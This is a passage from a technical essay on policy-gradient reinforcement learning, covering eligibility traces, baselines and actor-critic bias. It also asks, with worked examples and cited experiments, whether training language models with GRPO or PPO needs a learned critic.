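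Williams worked mainly on tasks of this kind, in which the reward depends only on the latest input and response, and his basic rule uses the reward where later versions use the return. Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein (2018), in *Striatal action-value neurons reconsidered*, use a REINFORCE learner with a single adjustable variable as an example of learning "in the absence of any value computation". By the standard that Loewenstein later adopted with Fox, the reward this learner has just received would count as a volatile estimate of value. In a bandit task both descriptions fit the same arithmetic, so no result from such a task could favour one over the other. Fox and Loewenstein suspect that the popularity of bandit tasks in behavioural research has helped create the impression that policy-gradient agents learn from reward alone.

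### Learning without computing a return

The argument so far favours Fox and Loewenstein, because immediate reward isn't enough and REINFORCE uses the return instead. But REINFORCE doesn't have to compute the return.

Take the update as Fox and Loewenstein write it, and write $\nabla \log \pi_t$ for the log-probability slope of the action at time $t$. In an episode of $T$ steps, the return from time $t$ is the sum of $\gamma^{k-t} r_{k+1}$ over all later steps $k$. The total update is therefore a double sum over pairs of an action and a later reward, and one can add up the pairs in either order:

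$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \nabla \log \pi_t \sum_{k=t}^{T-1} \gamma^{k-t} r_{k+1} \;=\; \sum_{k=0}^{T-1} r_{k+1} \sum_{t=0}^{k} \gamma^{k-t}\,\nabla \log \pi_t \;=\; \sum_{k=0}^{T-1} r_{k+1}\,z_k.$$

On the left, the agent takes each action and collects the rewards that came after it. On the right, it takes each reward and collects the actions that came before it. The inner sum on the right is an *eligibility trace*, and the agent can keep it up to date with one line of arithmetic per step:

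$$z_k = \gamma z_{k-1} + \nabla \log \pi_k, \qquad z_{-1} = 0.$$

At each step the agent shrinks the old trace, adds the gradient of the log-probability of the action it has just taken, and multiplies the result by the reward it receives. It never adds rewards together. For the exact gradient, with the factor $\gamma^t$ restored, the trace does not shrink, and the agent instead discounts each reward by the number of steps since the start. *Infinite-Horizon Policy-Gradient Estimation* (Baxter and Bartlett, 2001) describes both kinds of trace.

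In the toy problem, an agent that goes Right has a trace of +0.5 on the preference for Right. The reward is 0, so the preferences don't change yet. The agent then goes Up. The trace on Right shrinks to 0.45, the trace on Up becomes 0.5, and a reward of 4 arrives. The preference for Right changes by $4 \times 0.45 = 1.8$. REINFORCE obtained the same change as $3.6 \times 0.5$, but here the agent never computes 3.6.

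Baxter and Bartlett point out that the individual products of reward and trace don't follow the gradient on average, although their sum over an episode does. In the toy problem, the average change to the preference for Right is −0.25 on the first step, the same error the immediate-reward learner makes, and +0.45 on the second. Together they give +0.2. An agent can hold the changes until the end of the episode or apply them immediately. If it applies them immediately, its policy shifts slightly during the episode, and convergence is harder to prove.

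The faster the trace shrinks, the less credit an action gets for later rewards. If the agent multiplies the old trace by $\beta$ instead of 0.9, the average update on the preference for Right under the half-and-half policy is $0.5\beta - 0.25$. Setting $\beta = 0$ gives the immediate-reward rule again. If $\beta$ is below 0.5, the agent at first learns to avoid Right, though if $\beta$ is above 0.25 it may recover by learning to go Up in time. Below 0.25 it can't recover, because even a certain reward of 4 contributes only $4\beta$, which is less than the 1 for going Left.

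Baxter and Bartlett treated $\beta$ as adjustable because they wanted to raise the average reward per step in tasks that never end, where a trace that didn't fade would grow noisier without limit. A fading trace biases the estimate. As $\beta$ approaches 1, this bias shrinks but the noise grows.

### How much memory a trace needs

The trace also removes the need to store whole trajectories, which Fox and Loewenstein claim a policy-gradient agent has to do. Their claim holds for plain REINFORCE. Williams noted in 1992 that an agent whose only reward comes at the end of an episode needs only "a single accumulator for each parameter". Baxter and Bartlett's algorithm stores two numbers per policy parameter, one for the trace and one for the running estimate of the gradient, however long the run lasts.

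That is eight numbers for the four preferences in the toy problem. The longest run has two steps, each with a state, an action and a reward, so recording it takes only six numbers. The trace saves memory when runs are long and there are few parameters. For a neural network with a million parameters, the trace alone takes a million numbers, and a record of a hundred steps might well be smaller.

So the claim is true of the algorithm that Fox and Loewenstein discuss but false of policy-gradient methods as a class. Their wider point about counting memory still holds, because even a trace is extra memory that basic Q-learning doesn't need.

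### Whether value can be read out of a trace

In the footnote mentioned in the previous section, Fox and Loewenstein argue that one can still calculate value from the trace. They compare the trace with the *successor representation*, a stored table of how often the agent can expect to visit each state in the future. Multiplying each expected number of visits by the reward in that state and adding the results gives the value.

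The comparison between a trace and a successor representation seems weak, because a successor representation contains expectations about the future, while a trace contains only what the agent has recently done. If the reward for Up rose from 4 to 40, an agent with a successor representation could work out the new value of S as soon as it was told the new reward. After a step to the Right, a trace holds the same numbers whether the reward for Up is 4 or 40, and no transformation of those numbers will yield a prediction.

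Once the reward has arrived, the return and the advantage can be recovered from the changes in the preferences. In the run of Right and Up, the change of 1.8 divided by the eligibility of 0.5 gives 3.6, the return. Averaged over many runs, the change of 0.2 divided by the probability of 0.5 gives 0.4, the advantage of Right. But this works because each preference in the toy problem belongs to one state and the agent visits that state once. Suppose a single parameter raised the probability of Right in S and of Up in B together, as the weights of a neural network commonly do. The run would change it by $4 \times (0.45 + 0.5) = 3.8$, the sum of 1.8 from S and 2 from B. Nobody could recover the two contributions or the two returns from that total alone.

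A defender of value could drop the talk of reading out and say instead that the trace learner uses returns in effect, since its updates add up to the same total. This is true, but it is an "as if" description, like those economists give of utility. Also, if any mechanism that gives later rewards their proper influence counts as representing value, then the claim that policy-gradient agents need value means little more than that they can learn from delayed reward.

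Sripada has a similar difficulty, because he locates the common currency in the cumulative rewards used to compute the updates, and a trace learner never computes cumulative rewards. The learner still needs a common currency for individual rewards, though not for expected returns. Its rewards must be on one scale, so that a reward of 4 moves the parameters four times as far as a reward of 1, whether it comes from food or from safety.

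### What an agent cannot do without

Suppose the reward for Up is 1 instead of 4. Going Right is now worth at most 0.9, so the agent should go Left. But the actions in S, their immediate rewards and the states they lead to have not changed. Whatever its algorithm, a learner that finds the best policy in both versions must have some way for a reward in B to change its preference in S. This is the sound part of Fox and Loewenstein's argument.

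An action can be linked to a later reward in several ways. Q-learning passes back its stored estimate for B. REINFORCE in its usual form stores the run until the return is known, while a trace learner keeps a fading record of its actions until the reward arrives. *Is Deep Hedging Reinforcement Learning?* (Godin, 2026) describes another method, from finance. A neural network repeatedly adjusts a portfolio along simulated price paths, and the only feedback is the hedging error at the end. Because the simulation is differentiable, the software can calculate directly how a small change in each earlier decision would have changed the final result. This method needs no value function and doesn't weight actions by their returns.

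Of these, only Q-learning stores an expectation of future reward, so Bennett and colleagues' point that an agent can learn a policy without learning values holds even when rewards are delayed. But learning without values is slower. Williams found episodic REINFORCE especially slow, which did not surprise him because it spreads credit or blame evenly over everything the agent did. Sutton and colleagues thought an agent needed a learned value function to learn quickly.

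## Choosing an estimate: returns, baselines and critics

A policy-gradient agent can learn without storing any values, but designers often give it a stored value function, mainly because returns are noisy. A single return is correct on average but can be far from the average, so an agent that learns from single returns needs many of them. In the toy problem, one can calculate how many it needs and how many fewer it would need with a stored value.

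### The noise in a single return

REINFORCE's three possible estimates of the slope for Right in S were −0.5, 1.8 and 0, around a true value of 0.2. The first comes from going Left, so half of all runs push the preference the wrong way. The *variance* of the estimate, its average squared distance from the mean, is

$$0.5\,(-0.5-0.2)^2 + 0.25\,(1.8-0.2)^2 + 0.25\,(0-0.2)^2 = 0.895.$$

Averaging over $n$ independent runs divides the variance by $n$. Even for one preference in a problem with two decisions, it takes about 90 runs for the average estimate to be two standard deviations above zero.

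Variance is usually higher in longer tasks, because the return for an early action includes the randomness of everything that happens later. Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *To Critic Or Not To Critic*, derive an upper bound on the variance that grows in proportion to the number of steps, even when the total reward stays between 0 and 1. Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *A Closer Look at Deep Policy Gradients*, measured the quality of gradient estimates on a simulated humanoid robot. With the usual 2,000 or so state–action pairs per update, the estimates agreed poorly with a reference computed from ten million pairs, and sometimes had no correlation with it, although the agents still improved.

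The raw return still has the advantage of introducing no *bias*, meaning that the average estimate equals the true gradient. When it fails, learning is slow and erratic, but collecting more runs per update helps.

### Subtracting a baseline

The cheapest remedy is to subtract a number, the *baseline*, from the return before using it. Any baseline $b(s)$ that doesn't depend on the action leaves the average update unchanged. Its contribution to that average is

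$$\sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\, b(s)\, \nabla \log \pi(a \mid s) = b(s) \sum_a \nabla \pi(a \mid s) = b(s)\, \nabla \sum_a \pi(a \mid s) = b(s)\, \nabla 1 = 0.$$

The probabilities add up to 1, so raising some lowers others by the same total. In S, the eligibility of Right is +0.5 half the time and −0.5 half the time, so any fixed multiple of it averages to zero.

With the baseline $V(S) = 1.4$, the three runs give estimates of 0.2, 1.1 and −0.7. The mean is still 0.2, but the variance falls to 0.405, so about 40 runs now give the same precision as 90 did without a baseline. No other baseline gives a lower variance here. A baseline of 4 would also keep the estimate unbiased, but it would raise the variance to about 2.1, more than twice the variance with no baseline.

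The simplest choice is one constant for all states, such as a running average of past returns, which requires storing only one number. *Beyond variance reduction* (Chung, Thomas and colleagues, 2020) showed that a constant can cause problems that the variance doesn't reveal. In the toy problem, baselines of 0 and 2.8 both give a variance of 0.895. But after a run in which the agent goes Left and gets a return of 1, the baseline of 0 makes Left more likely, because the return is above it, while the baseline of 2.8 makes Left less likely. Both baselines give the correct gradient on average, but the low one reinforces whatever the agent happens to do first.

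Chung and colleagues call this committal behaviour. They tested it in a bandit with rewards of 1 and 0 and a baseline of −1, using the natural policy gradient, a variant that makes larger changes to improbable actions. Between 5 and 22 percent of runs settled on the worse action, and larger step sizes made the problem worse. The ordinary policy gradient is safer, and they prove a convergence result for it, though they saw similar behaviour in experiments. *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (2023) adds that using the value function as a baseline can guarantee that the natural gradient reaches the best policy, and attributes this to less aggressive updates. When the baseline is too low, the policy loses its randomness early in training, and different runs settle on different actions.

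### A separate baseline for each state

A constant baseline also can't suit every state. Suppose returns are near 100 from one state and near 0 from another. A baseline of 50 makes every action taken in the first state more likely and every action taken in the second less likely, however good or bad the action was, and this error only averages out over many samples. The natural alternative is $V(s)$, which the agent then has to learn and store.

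Mistakes in these values are fairly harmless if the agent uses them only as a baseline, because the proof above doesn't require $b(s)$ to be accurate. *LE CRITIQUE* (Venkatraman, Dinot and Aitchison, 2026) also notes that a badly trained value baseline can make the gradient noisier but doesn't bias it. On a simulated walking task, Ilyas and colleagues found that the learned values were off by about 50 percent. These values reduced the variance much less than accurate values would have. Even so, agents trained without any baseline earned almost ten times less reward than agents that used them.

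Subtracting the value of the action itself, instead of the value of the state, would remove the difference the agent is trying to learn. In S, the agent would subtract 1 after Left and 1.8 after Right, and the average update would be zero. The agent can add the missing part back as a separate term, but in the toy problem this only brings the variance back to 0.405. Tucker, Bhupatiraju and colleagues (2018) found in *The Mirage of Action-Dependent Baselines in Reinforcement Learning* that learned baselines of this kind also did not reduce variance below what a state baseline achieved in standard control tasks. They traced the gains in earlier papers to implementation details that had introduced bias.

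Their explanation splits the variance into a part that comes from which action the agent took and a part that comes from what happened afterwards. In S these are 0.49 and 0.405. The baseline $V(S)$ removes the 0.49 completely but cannot reduce the 0.405, which comes from the agent going Up on some visits to B and Down on others.

### Bootstrapping from a critic

To remove that second part, the agent can stop waiting for the outcome in B and use its stored estimate $V(B)$ instead. The resulting estimate of the advantage is the *temporal-difference error*,

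$$\delta_t = r_{t+1} + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t).$$

The temporal-difference error measures how much better things look after one step than the agent expected. With correct values, going Right gives $0 + 0.9 \times 2 - 1.4 = 0.4$ and going Left gives $1 - 1.4 = -0.4$. These are the two actions' advantages. Multiplying each by its eligibility gives 0.2, so every run yields the true slope, with zero variance.

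An *actor-critic* method trains a policy, the actor, with a learned value function, the critic. In the basic version, the same temporal-difference error $\delta_t$ scales the change to the policy and corrects the critic through $V(s_t) \leftarrow V(s_t) + \alpha\,\delta_t$. Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, reserve the term "actor-critic" for methods that replace returns with a value function, while Fox and Loewenstein extend it even to plain REINFORCE.

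Now suppose that the critic is wrong and holds $V(B) = 0.5$. It could have learned this number while the agent was still going Up only one time in eight. Going Right now gives a temporal-difference error of $0.45 - 1.4 = -0.95$, and the average update to the preference for Right is

$$0.5 \times 0.2 + 0.5 \times (-0.475) = -0.1375.$$

The estimate has the wrong sign, and averaging over more runs reduces the noise without correcting the sign. If the critic's value for S were 0.725, consistent with its error about B, every run would give the same wrong-signed estimate, −0.1375. Agreement between runs is therefore no evidence that a bootstrapped estimate is right.

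| Estimate for Right in S | After Left | After Right, Up | After Right, Down | Mean | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw return | −0.5 | 1.8 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.895 |
| Return minus V(S) = 1.4 | 0.2 | 1.1 | −0.7 | 0.2 | 0.405 |
| Bootstrapped, V(B) = 2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Bootstrapped, V(B) = 0.5 | 0.2 | −0.475 | −0.475 | −0.1375 | 0.114 |

More experience can still help by correcting the critic. Each visit to B moves $V(B)$ towards 2, and the update has the correct sign once $V(B)$ passes about 1.11. Until then, the agent learns to avoid Right, which is the only way to reach B. Whether it recovers depends on whether the critic learns faster than the policy changes. Schulman and colleagues consider bias more dangerous than variance because, even with unlimited samples, a biased method may fail to converge or may settle on a poor policy.

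### Generalized advantage estimation

The agent doesn't have to choose between the observed return and the critic. *Generalized advantage estimation*, which Schulman and colleagues developed, blends them by adding up the temporal-difference errors along a run:

$$\hat{A}_t = \delta_t + (\gamma\lambda)\,\delta_{t+1} + (\gamma\lambda)^2\,\delta_{t+2} + \dots$$

$\lambda$, a number between 0 and 1, controls the blend. At $\lambda = 0$, only the first error remains, and the agent relies on the critic for everything after the next step. At $\lambda = 1$, the critic's values for later states cancel out of the sum, leaving the observed return minus the baseline, $G_t - V(s_t)$.

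A run of Right and Up shows the cancellation. With the correct critic, the two errors are 0.4 and 2, and at $\lambda = 1$ they add up to $0.4 + 0.9 \times 2 = 2.2$. With the wrong critic, they are −0.95 and 3.5, which also add up to $-0.95 + 0.9 \times 3.5 = 2.2$. The wrong critic undervalues B, which lowers the first error by 1.35 and raises the second by 1.5, or 1.35 after discounting.

| λ | Mean, V(B) = 2 | Variance, V(B) = 2 | Mean, V(B) = 0.5 | Variance, V(B) = 0.5 |
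|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 | 0 | −0.138 | 0.114 |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.101 | 0.031 | 0.130 |
| 0.95 | 0.2 | 0.366 | 0.183 | 0.366 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.405 | 0.2 | 0.405 |

A lower $\lambda$ is better when the critic is correct, but with this wrong critic the agent needs a $\lambda$ above about 0.41 to get the sign right. An agent usually can't tell whether its critic is correct, so designers tend to set $\lambda$ by trial and error.

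Relying on a bad critic can make results inconsistent, as an experiment on a simpler task shows. In *Deconstructing Actor-Critic*, Shah, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained agents to tune a pump controller in a simulated water-treatment plant. Rewards were immediate, so there was nothing to bootstrap, but the agent could replace the noisy reward with a critic's estimate of it. When the agents relied entirely on the critic, some runs did well and others failed. A weight of 0.9 on the observed reward and 0.1 on the critic worked best, and larger critic networks made the results more consistent. Repeating a training run with different random seeds is therefore a useful check. Another is to measure how much of the variation in returns the critic's predictions account for, which *EVPO* (2026) uses to monitor critics in language-model training.

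### When a critic pays for itself

If a critic reduces noise but adds bias, it should help less as samples become more plentiful. Wei and colleagues tested this on two simulated control tasks, swinging up a pendulum and making a two-legged "cheetah" run. They compared critics with GRPO, a critic-free method that scores each run against the average of several runs from the same start. They varied the number of runs per update from 4 to 65,536 and the length of each run from 5 to 200 steps.

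With 4 runs per update, the critic was ahead in every setting except the shortest pendulum task. With 65,536 runs, the critic-free method led or tied in 15 of 18 comparisons. In the pendulum task, the critic-free method needed more runs per update to beat a heavily bootstrapping critic as the runs got longer. It took the lead at 4 runs per update when runs had 5 steps, at 256 when they had 25, and at 65,536 when they had 200. In the longest cheetah task, critics that bootstrapped lightly were still ahead at the largest batch size.

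These results fit the calculation well, but they also suggest that bootstrapping is not the main source of the benefit. On a scale from 0 to 1, a critic used only as a baseline ($\lambda = 1$) scored within 0.004 of the most lightly bootstrapped critic at every batch size.

de Oliveira, Frujeri and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Without Critics?*, compared more kinds of baseline on five control tasks, using PPO, a popular policy-gradient method that limits how far each update can move the policy. They replaced its critic with no baseline, a moving average, a batch average or even a random number. The critic won clearly on four tasks. On the fifth, balancing a pole on a cart, where episodes are short, the critic-free versions often did better. The substitutes differed little from one another, which is a poor result for constant baselines. However, the version with a critic also discounted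 later rewards and updated after shorter stretches of experience, so the critic may not explain the whole gap.

### From a requirement to a trade

An agent does not logically need stored values, because it can estimate the gradient as precisely as it likes from raw returns alone, given enough runs. Stored values reduce the number of runs it needs, but learning and storing them takes computation and memory. If the agent bootstraps from the values instead of using them only as a baseline, it also introduces bias.

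In the toy problem, an actor-critic agent with $\lambda = 0$ stores only two numbers beyond its four preferences, $V(S)$ and $V(B)$, and like a Q-learner it can discard each step after using it. At any higher $\lambda$ it must also keep a trace or a record of the run, but errors in the critic do the most damage at $\lambda = 0$. With neural networks, even $\lambda = 0$ may not save memory, since the critic may be as large as the policy. In Schulman and colleagues' experiments, each had more than 10,000 parameters.

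So whether we should expect a particular learner to store values depends on its circumstances. A simulated robot that can run 65,000 episodes between updates may do without them. An animal that gets a few dozen trials, with long delays before reward, would benefit much more from them. It is therefore reasonable to guess that the animal stores values, but the fact that it learned doesn't prove it.

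## Whether language-model training needs a critic

Reinforcement learning on language models is the largest practical test of learning without stored values. One answer can take tens of thousands of actions and usually earns a single reward at the end. The previous section's reasoning implies that a critic should be especially useful under these conditions. Yet most open-source developers gave up critics starting in 2025, as Wei and colleagues recount, and interest in them has only recently returned.

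### Text generation as a decision process

A language model writes one *token*, a word or piece of a word, at a time. Shan, Zhong and colleagues (2026) describe this as a decision process in *Bringing Value Models Back*. The state is the prompt plus everything written so far, the action is the next token, and the next state is the current state with that token added. The reward is zero until the last step, when a checker gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Developers usually set the discount factor to 1. A terminal agent, which types commands and reads the computer's replies, fits the same description, but its next state also depends on those replies.

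With rewards like these, the value of an unfinished answer is the probability that the model will finish it correctly if it continues as it usually does. In a single-turn answer, only the choice of tokens is random, so the advantage of a token is the change it makes to that probability. If a model solves a problem 25 percent of the time and a good first step raises its chances to 60 percent, the advantage of that step is 0.35.

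### From PPO to GRPO

Developers first used reinforcement learning on language models mainly to fit human preferences, and their usual algorithm was PPO with a critic. The critic was typically a copy of the language model that output one number instead of a next token, and they discarded it after training. PPO compares each token's probability under the updated policy with its probability under the policy that wrote the answer. Writing $\rho_t$ for the ratio of the two and $\hat{A}_t$ for the estimated advantage, PPO maximises the average of

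$$\min\bigl(\rho_t \hat{A}_t,\; \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\,\hat{A}_t\bigr).$$

The clip function limits the ratio of a token's new probability to its old one to between $1-\epsilon$ and $1+\epsilon$. If $\epsilon$ is 0.2 and a token with a positive advantage had a probability of 0.5, raising its probability above 0.6 does not increase the objective further. The formula requires an advantage estimate, and a critic is only one way to get it.

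In 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), which keeps the clipped objective but estimates the advantage from several answers to the same prompt. The company then used it to train DeepSeek-R1, its 2025 reasoning model. According to Wei and colleagues, developers who did the same cited lower memory use, simpler code and the unreliability of learned values. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), a survey, calls dropping the critic a reversal of normal practice, since actor-critic and value-based methods dominate elsewhere in reinforcement learning. It adds that the critic is usually as large as the language model and so doubles the memory required.

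Some of the evidence against critics may reflect a bad setting. Venkatraman and colleagues note that the DeepSeek-R1 paper compares only two values of $\lambda$, 0.95 and 1. At 0.95, the final reward reaches a token 1,000 steps earlier with a weight of $0.95^{1000}$, about $5 \times 10^{-23}$, so the early tokens learn almost entirely from the critic's own predictions. VAPO, a critic-based method from 2025, avoids this by tying $\lambda$ to the length $H$ of the answer:

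$$\lambda = 1 - \frac{1}{\alpha H}.$$

The observed reward then has a weight of about $e^{-1/\alpha}$ for the first token of a long answer, regardless of the answer's exact length. This weight is 0.51 for $\alpha = 1.5$, 0.14 for $\alpha = 0.5$ and nearly zero for $\alpha = 0.1$.

### Four answers to one prompt

Suppose a model writes four answers to a prompt and only the first is correct. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. GRPO subtracts the mean from each reward and divides the result by the standard deviation. The variant Dr. GRPO leaves out the division because dividing changes how much weight different prompts get.

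| Answer | Reward | Minus group mean | Divided by standard deviation | Reward minus mean of the other three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 0.75 | 1.73 | 1 |
| Each of the others | 0 | −0.25 | −0.58 | −0.33 |

Every token in an answer gets the same advantage. The update therefore favours everything in the correct answer, including any false starts, and counts against everything in the wrong ones, including any good steps. As in REINFORCE, these errors average out over many answers. If all four answers were right or all four wrong, every advantage would be zero and the model would learn nothing from the prompt.

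The group mean of 0.25 estimates the model's chance of solving the problem, which is the value of the prompt. The estimate is noisy. If the true chance is 25 percent, the mean of four answers has a standard error of about 0.22. GRPO uses the estimate for one update and then discards it, so the estimate is "volatile" in Fox and Loewenstein's sense. It is a more convincing example than their own, the single return in REINFORCE, because it averages several runs from the same state and serves as a baseline, where an actor-critic method would use $V(s)$. Venkatraman and colleagues likewise describe the mean reward of the *other* answers, used in the last column of the table, as a value function that needs no training. GRPO's centred advantages are exactly three quarters of the numbers in that column, so including an answer's own reward shortens the average step without changing its direction.

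A critic-free method can therefore still estimate value. But the estimate covers only the prompt, not later states, and it never improves with practice. Bennett and colleagues meant this kind of improvement when they denied that policy-gradient agents learn values. The estimate also requires restarting from exactly the same state several times, which is easy in software but rarely possible for an animal.

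### What changes with batch size

Wei and colleagues compared the two approaches in more than 1,200 training runs, 96 of them with language models. Both methods used the same policy objective and the same number of responses per update, but they estimated advantages differently. In mathematics, a 3-billion-parameter model trained on 10,000 problems and could write answers of up to 4,096 tokens, with three runs per setting. In the terminal tasks, a 4-billion-parameter model could take up to 64 turns and use up to 65,536 tokens, with one run per setting. The table gives average test scores in percent. A smaller $\alpha$ means heavier reliance on the critic.

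| Task | Responses per update | GRPO | PPO, α = 0.1 | PPO, α = 0.5 | PPO, α = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 4 | 40.3 | 42.4 | 43.0 | 41.5 |
| Mathematics | 16 | 43.3 | 44.7 | 45.2 | 44.3 |
| Mathematics | 64 | 44.9 | 45.9 | 45.7 | 45.8 |
| Mathematics | 256 | 46.5 | 46.0 | 47.3 | 47.2 |
| Mathematics | 1,024 | 48.3 | 46.3 | 48.1 | 47.9 |
| Mathematics | 4,096 | 48.1 | 46.9 | 48.2 | 48.1 |
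| Terminal | 128 | 29.1 | not tested | 33.8 | 32.0 |
| Terminal | 512 | 32.9 | not tested | 37.5 | 38.8 |
| Terminal | 2,048 | 38.9 | not tested | 39.1 | 38.5 |

With few responses, the best critic beat GRPO by up to 2.7 points in mathematics and 5.9 points in the terminal tasks. With the largest batches, GRPO tied with the critics that bootstrapped lightly and beat the one that bootstrapped heavily. This is the trade-off between noise and bias described in the previous section.

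The critic can also save computation, even though training it takes extra work. In the terminal tasks, PPO with 128 responses per update scored slightly higher than GRPO with 512, and it used an estimated 91 GPU-hours against 342. The 91 hours exclude about 50 hours of critic preparation shared by all the PPO terminal runs, but even if all of it were counted toward a single run, that run would have used less than half as many GPU-hours as GRPO. At 2,048 responses, however, GRPO matched PPO's scores with 18 to 29 percent less computation.

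Longer tasks favour the critic. In the pendulum and cheetah experiments, Wei and colleagues measured a *noise scale* $\nu$, the variance of the gradient estimate from a single run relative to the squared length of the average estimate. They approximate the agreement between an estimate from $B$ runs and the true gradient, measured as a cosine, by

$$\frac{c}{\sqrt{1 + \nu/B}},$$

where $c$ is the agreement that remains however many runs there are. It is 1 for an estimator whose average points in the right direction. For GRPO on the cheetah, $\nu$ rose from 144 with 5-step runs to 4,032 with 200-step runs. With 64 runs per update and $c = 1$, the formula gives a cosine of about 0.55 for the short runs and 0.12 for the long ones. A critic lowers $\nu$, but bootstrapping from an imperfect critic lowers $c$ as well.

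The language-model results fit this pattern, since GRPO needed larger batches to catch up in the terminal tasks than in mathematics. But the two settings also differed in model, rewards and training procedure, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of length.

### What a baseline can and cannot credit

In the control tasks, a critic used only as a baseline did about as well as one that bootstrapped lightly. Most of the critic's benefit therefore probably came from giving each later state its own baseline, which a group mean can't do. Much of the 2026 work on language models also uses the critic only as a baseline, by setting $\lambda = 1$. The advantage of a token is then the final reward minus the value of the text before it.

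This limits how much a critic can help with *credit assignment*, which means working out which steps helped. Suppose the answer whose good first step raised the chance of success from 0.25 to 0.6 then makes a mistake in the next step and ends up wrong. The mistake gets $0 - 0.6 = -0.6$, a heavier penalty than GRPO would give it. But the good first step gets $0 - 0.25 = -0.25$, the same penalty GRPO would give it if the group mean were accurate. The first step gets its true credit only as an average over many answers that begin with it, which is $0.6 \times 0.75 + 0.4 \times (-0.25) = 0.35$. The agent would have to bootstrap to get 0.35 from a single answer.

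For language models, a little bootstrapping may help more than it did in the control tasks. Venkatraman and colleagues got clearly higher rewards on a mixture of reasoning puzzles with a $\lambda$ of about 0.9999 than with $\lambda = 1$. The lower value reduced the weight of the final reward to about 40 percent at the first token of the longest answers.

### One answer per prompt

A critic also removes the need to sample a group of answers to each prompt. GRPO can't use any answer in a group until the slowest is finished, which wastes time when some agents take far longer than others. In *Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, Hou, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a 30-billion-parameter model on one answer per prompt, updating the critic twice for every policy update. With 128 responses per batch, the model scored 97.3 percent on the AIME 2025 mathematics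 competition, compared with 93.5 percent for a version of GRPO with the same clipping rule. On SWE-Bench Verified, a test of software repair, it scored 29.8, compared with 27.0 for GRPO.

Hou and colleagues also tried storing only the average of the last eight rewards for each prompt. This did reasonably well but stayed far behind the critic, so tracking how hard each prompt is does not seem to be enough. Their method was then used in training GLM-5.2, an open model with 750 billion parameters.

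The instability that put developers off critics may have had other causes. Qi, Zhou and Lee (2026), in *Best Practice Critic Optimization*, trained a small model on 1,460 problems it could already solve, so that any failure would point to the training procedure. Ordinary PPO collapsed. Training became stable when they kept the critic at $\lambda = 1$ and changed only the clipping rule, so that it limited the absolute change in a token's probability instead of the ratio of new to old probability. Lowering $\lambda$ to 0.99 made training unstable again, because the critic was predicting success probabilities below 0 and above 1. Restricting its predictions to between 0 and 1 solved the problem.

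Qi and colleagues also found that a common check on critics, the share of the variation in its targets that the critic explains, can be misleading. When the targets contained the critic's own earlier predictions, this share rose close to 100 percent while the policy's training was still unstable. The check is informative only when the targets are the rewards the model actually received. The group's final recipe used one answer per prompt and matched or beat Dr. GRPO with 16 answers per prompt, given the same total number of responses. *EasyPPO* (2026) traces critic instability to two further causes. One is how training treats answers that run over the length limit, and the other is that returns are much noisier in some cases than in others.

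### Critics that reason and critics that see the answer

An ordinary critic estimates the value of an unfinished answer in a single pass through the network. Shan and colleagues argue that some value functions need more sequential computation than one pass allows, however large the network. They trained critics of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters to predict how often a fixed model would succeed from a given point, and repeated each training run ten times. The larger critics were hardly more accurate than the smaller ones, and results varied sharply between repetitions.

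Their alternative is a *generative critic*, which writes out its reasoning before giving a score from 0 to 10. It was more accurate than an ordinary critic at every model size, and it improved with size. It picked the best of eight possible continuations 33 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for an ordinary critic and 12.5 percent for chance. When Shan and colleagues prompted GPT-5, a much stronger general model, without training it for the task, it predicted success poorly. Its mean squared error was 0.129, compared with 0.051 for their trained 8-billion-parameter critic. Value depends on the policy, so a model that can judge whether a solution is right may still be poor at predicting how often a different model will finish it correctly.

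The gain for the policy was smaller. Over six mathematics benchmarks, the model trained with the generative critic averaged 51.9 percent, compared with 50.9 for three runs with an ordinary pretrained critic and 50.0 for three runs of GRPO. The generative critic had only one run, which scored 0.7 points above the best run with an ordinary critic. Including preparation, that run took about 4.5 times as much computation as GRPO.

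Giving the critic the reference answer can also make reward easier to predict. The policy never receives this *privileged* information, and the policy gradient stays unbiased because the answer doesn't depend on which token the model picks next. Venkatraman and colleagues tested this on reasoning puzzles, code prediction and Sudoku with a 4-billion-parameter model. For code prediction, they gave the critic the model's other answers to the same prompt and their rewards instead of the reference answer. The privileged critic did best in every comparison. It helped most in Sudoku, where an ordinary critic has to solve much of the puzzle to tell whether a half-filled grid can still lead to a solution.

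Wei and colleagues found almost no such benefit in mathematics. By the last token of an answer, their privileged critic explained 97 percent of the variation in rewards and an ordinary one 53 percent. But the trained models' accuracy differed by at most 0.9 points on validation problems and 0.3 on the test average. They tested batch sizes from 16 to 4,096, so batch size can't explain the disagreement. The task is a more likely explanation. The two critics performed almost identically near the start of an answer, and the privileged one did better later, when many of the important choices may already have been made.

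### Values that stay flat within an answer

In *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO*, Li, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested whether critics track changes in the chance of success within a single answer. They stopped answers at 19 points, had the model continue 128 to 256 times from each point, and counted the successes. The measured chance of success often rose or fell sharply from one point to the next, while the critic's prediction barely moved. They call this *value flattening*. A completely flat critic could do little more than a group mean, though it would need only one answer per prompt.

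Part of their explanation is that training gives the critic the same target, the final reward $R$, at every token. For predictions $v_1, \dots, v_T$ with mean $\bar{v}$, the average squared error over an answer is

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t}(v_t - R)^2 = (\bar{v} - R)^2 + \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t}(v_t - \bar{v})^2.$$

The last term penalises any variation within the answer. On a correct answer, predictions of 0.2 and then 0.8 have an average squared error of 0.34, while a constant 0.5 has an error of 0.25. The penalty can't be the full explanation, because over enough answers the error is still lowest when every prediction equals the true value. It presumably matters because long answers rarely share more than their opening, so the critic is trained on few different outcomes for the same text. Li and colleagues add that neighbouring states differ by one token and so produce nearly identical updates.

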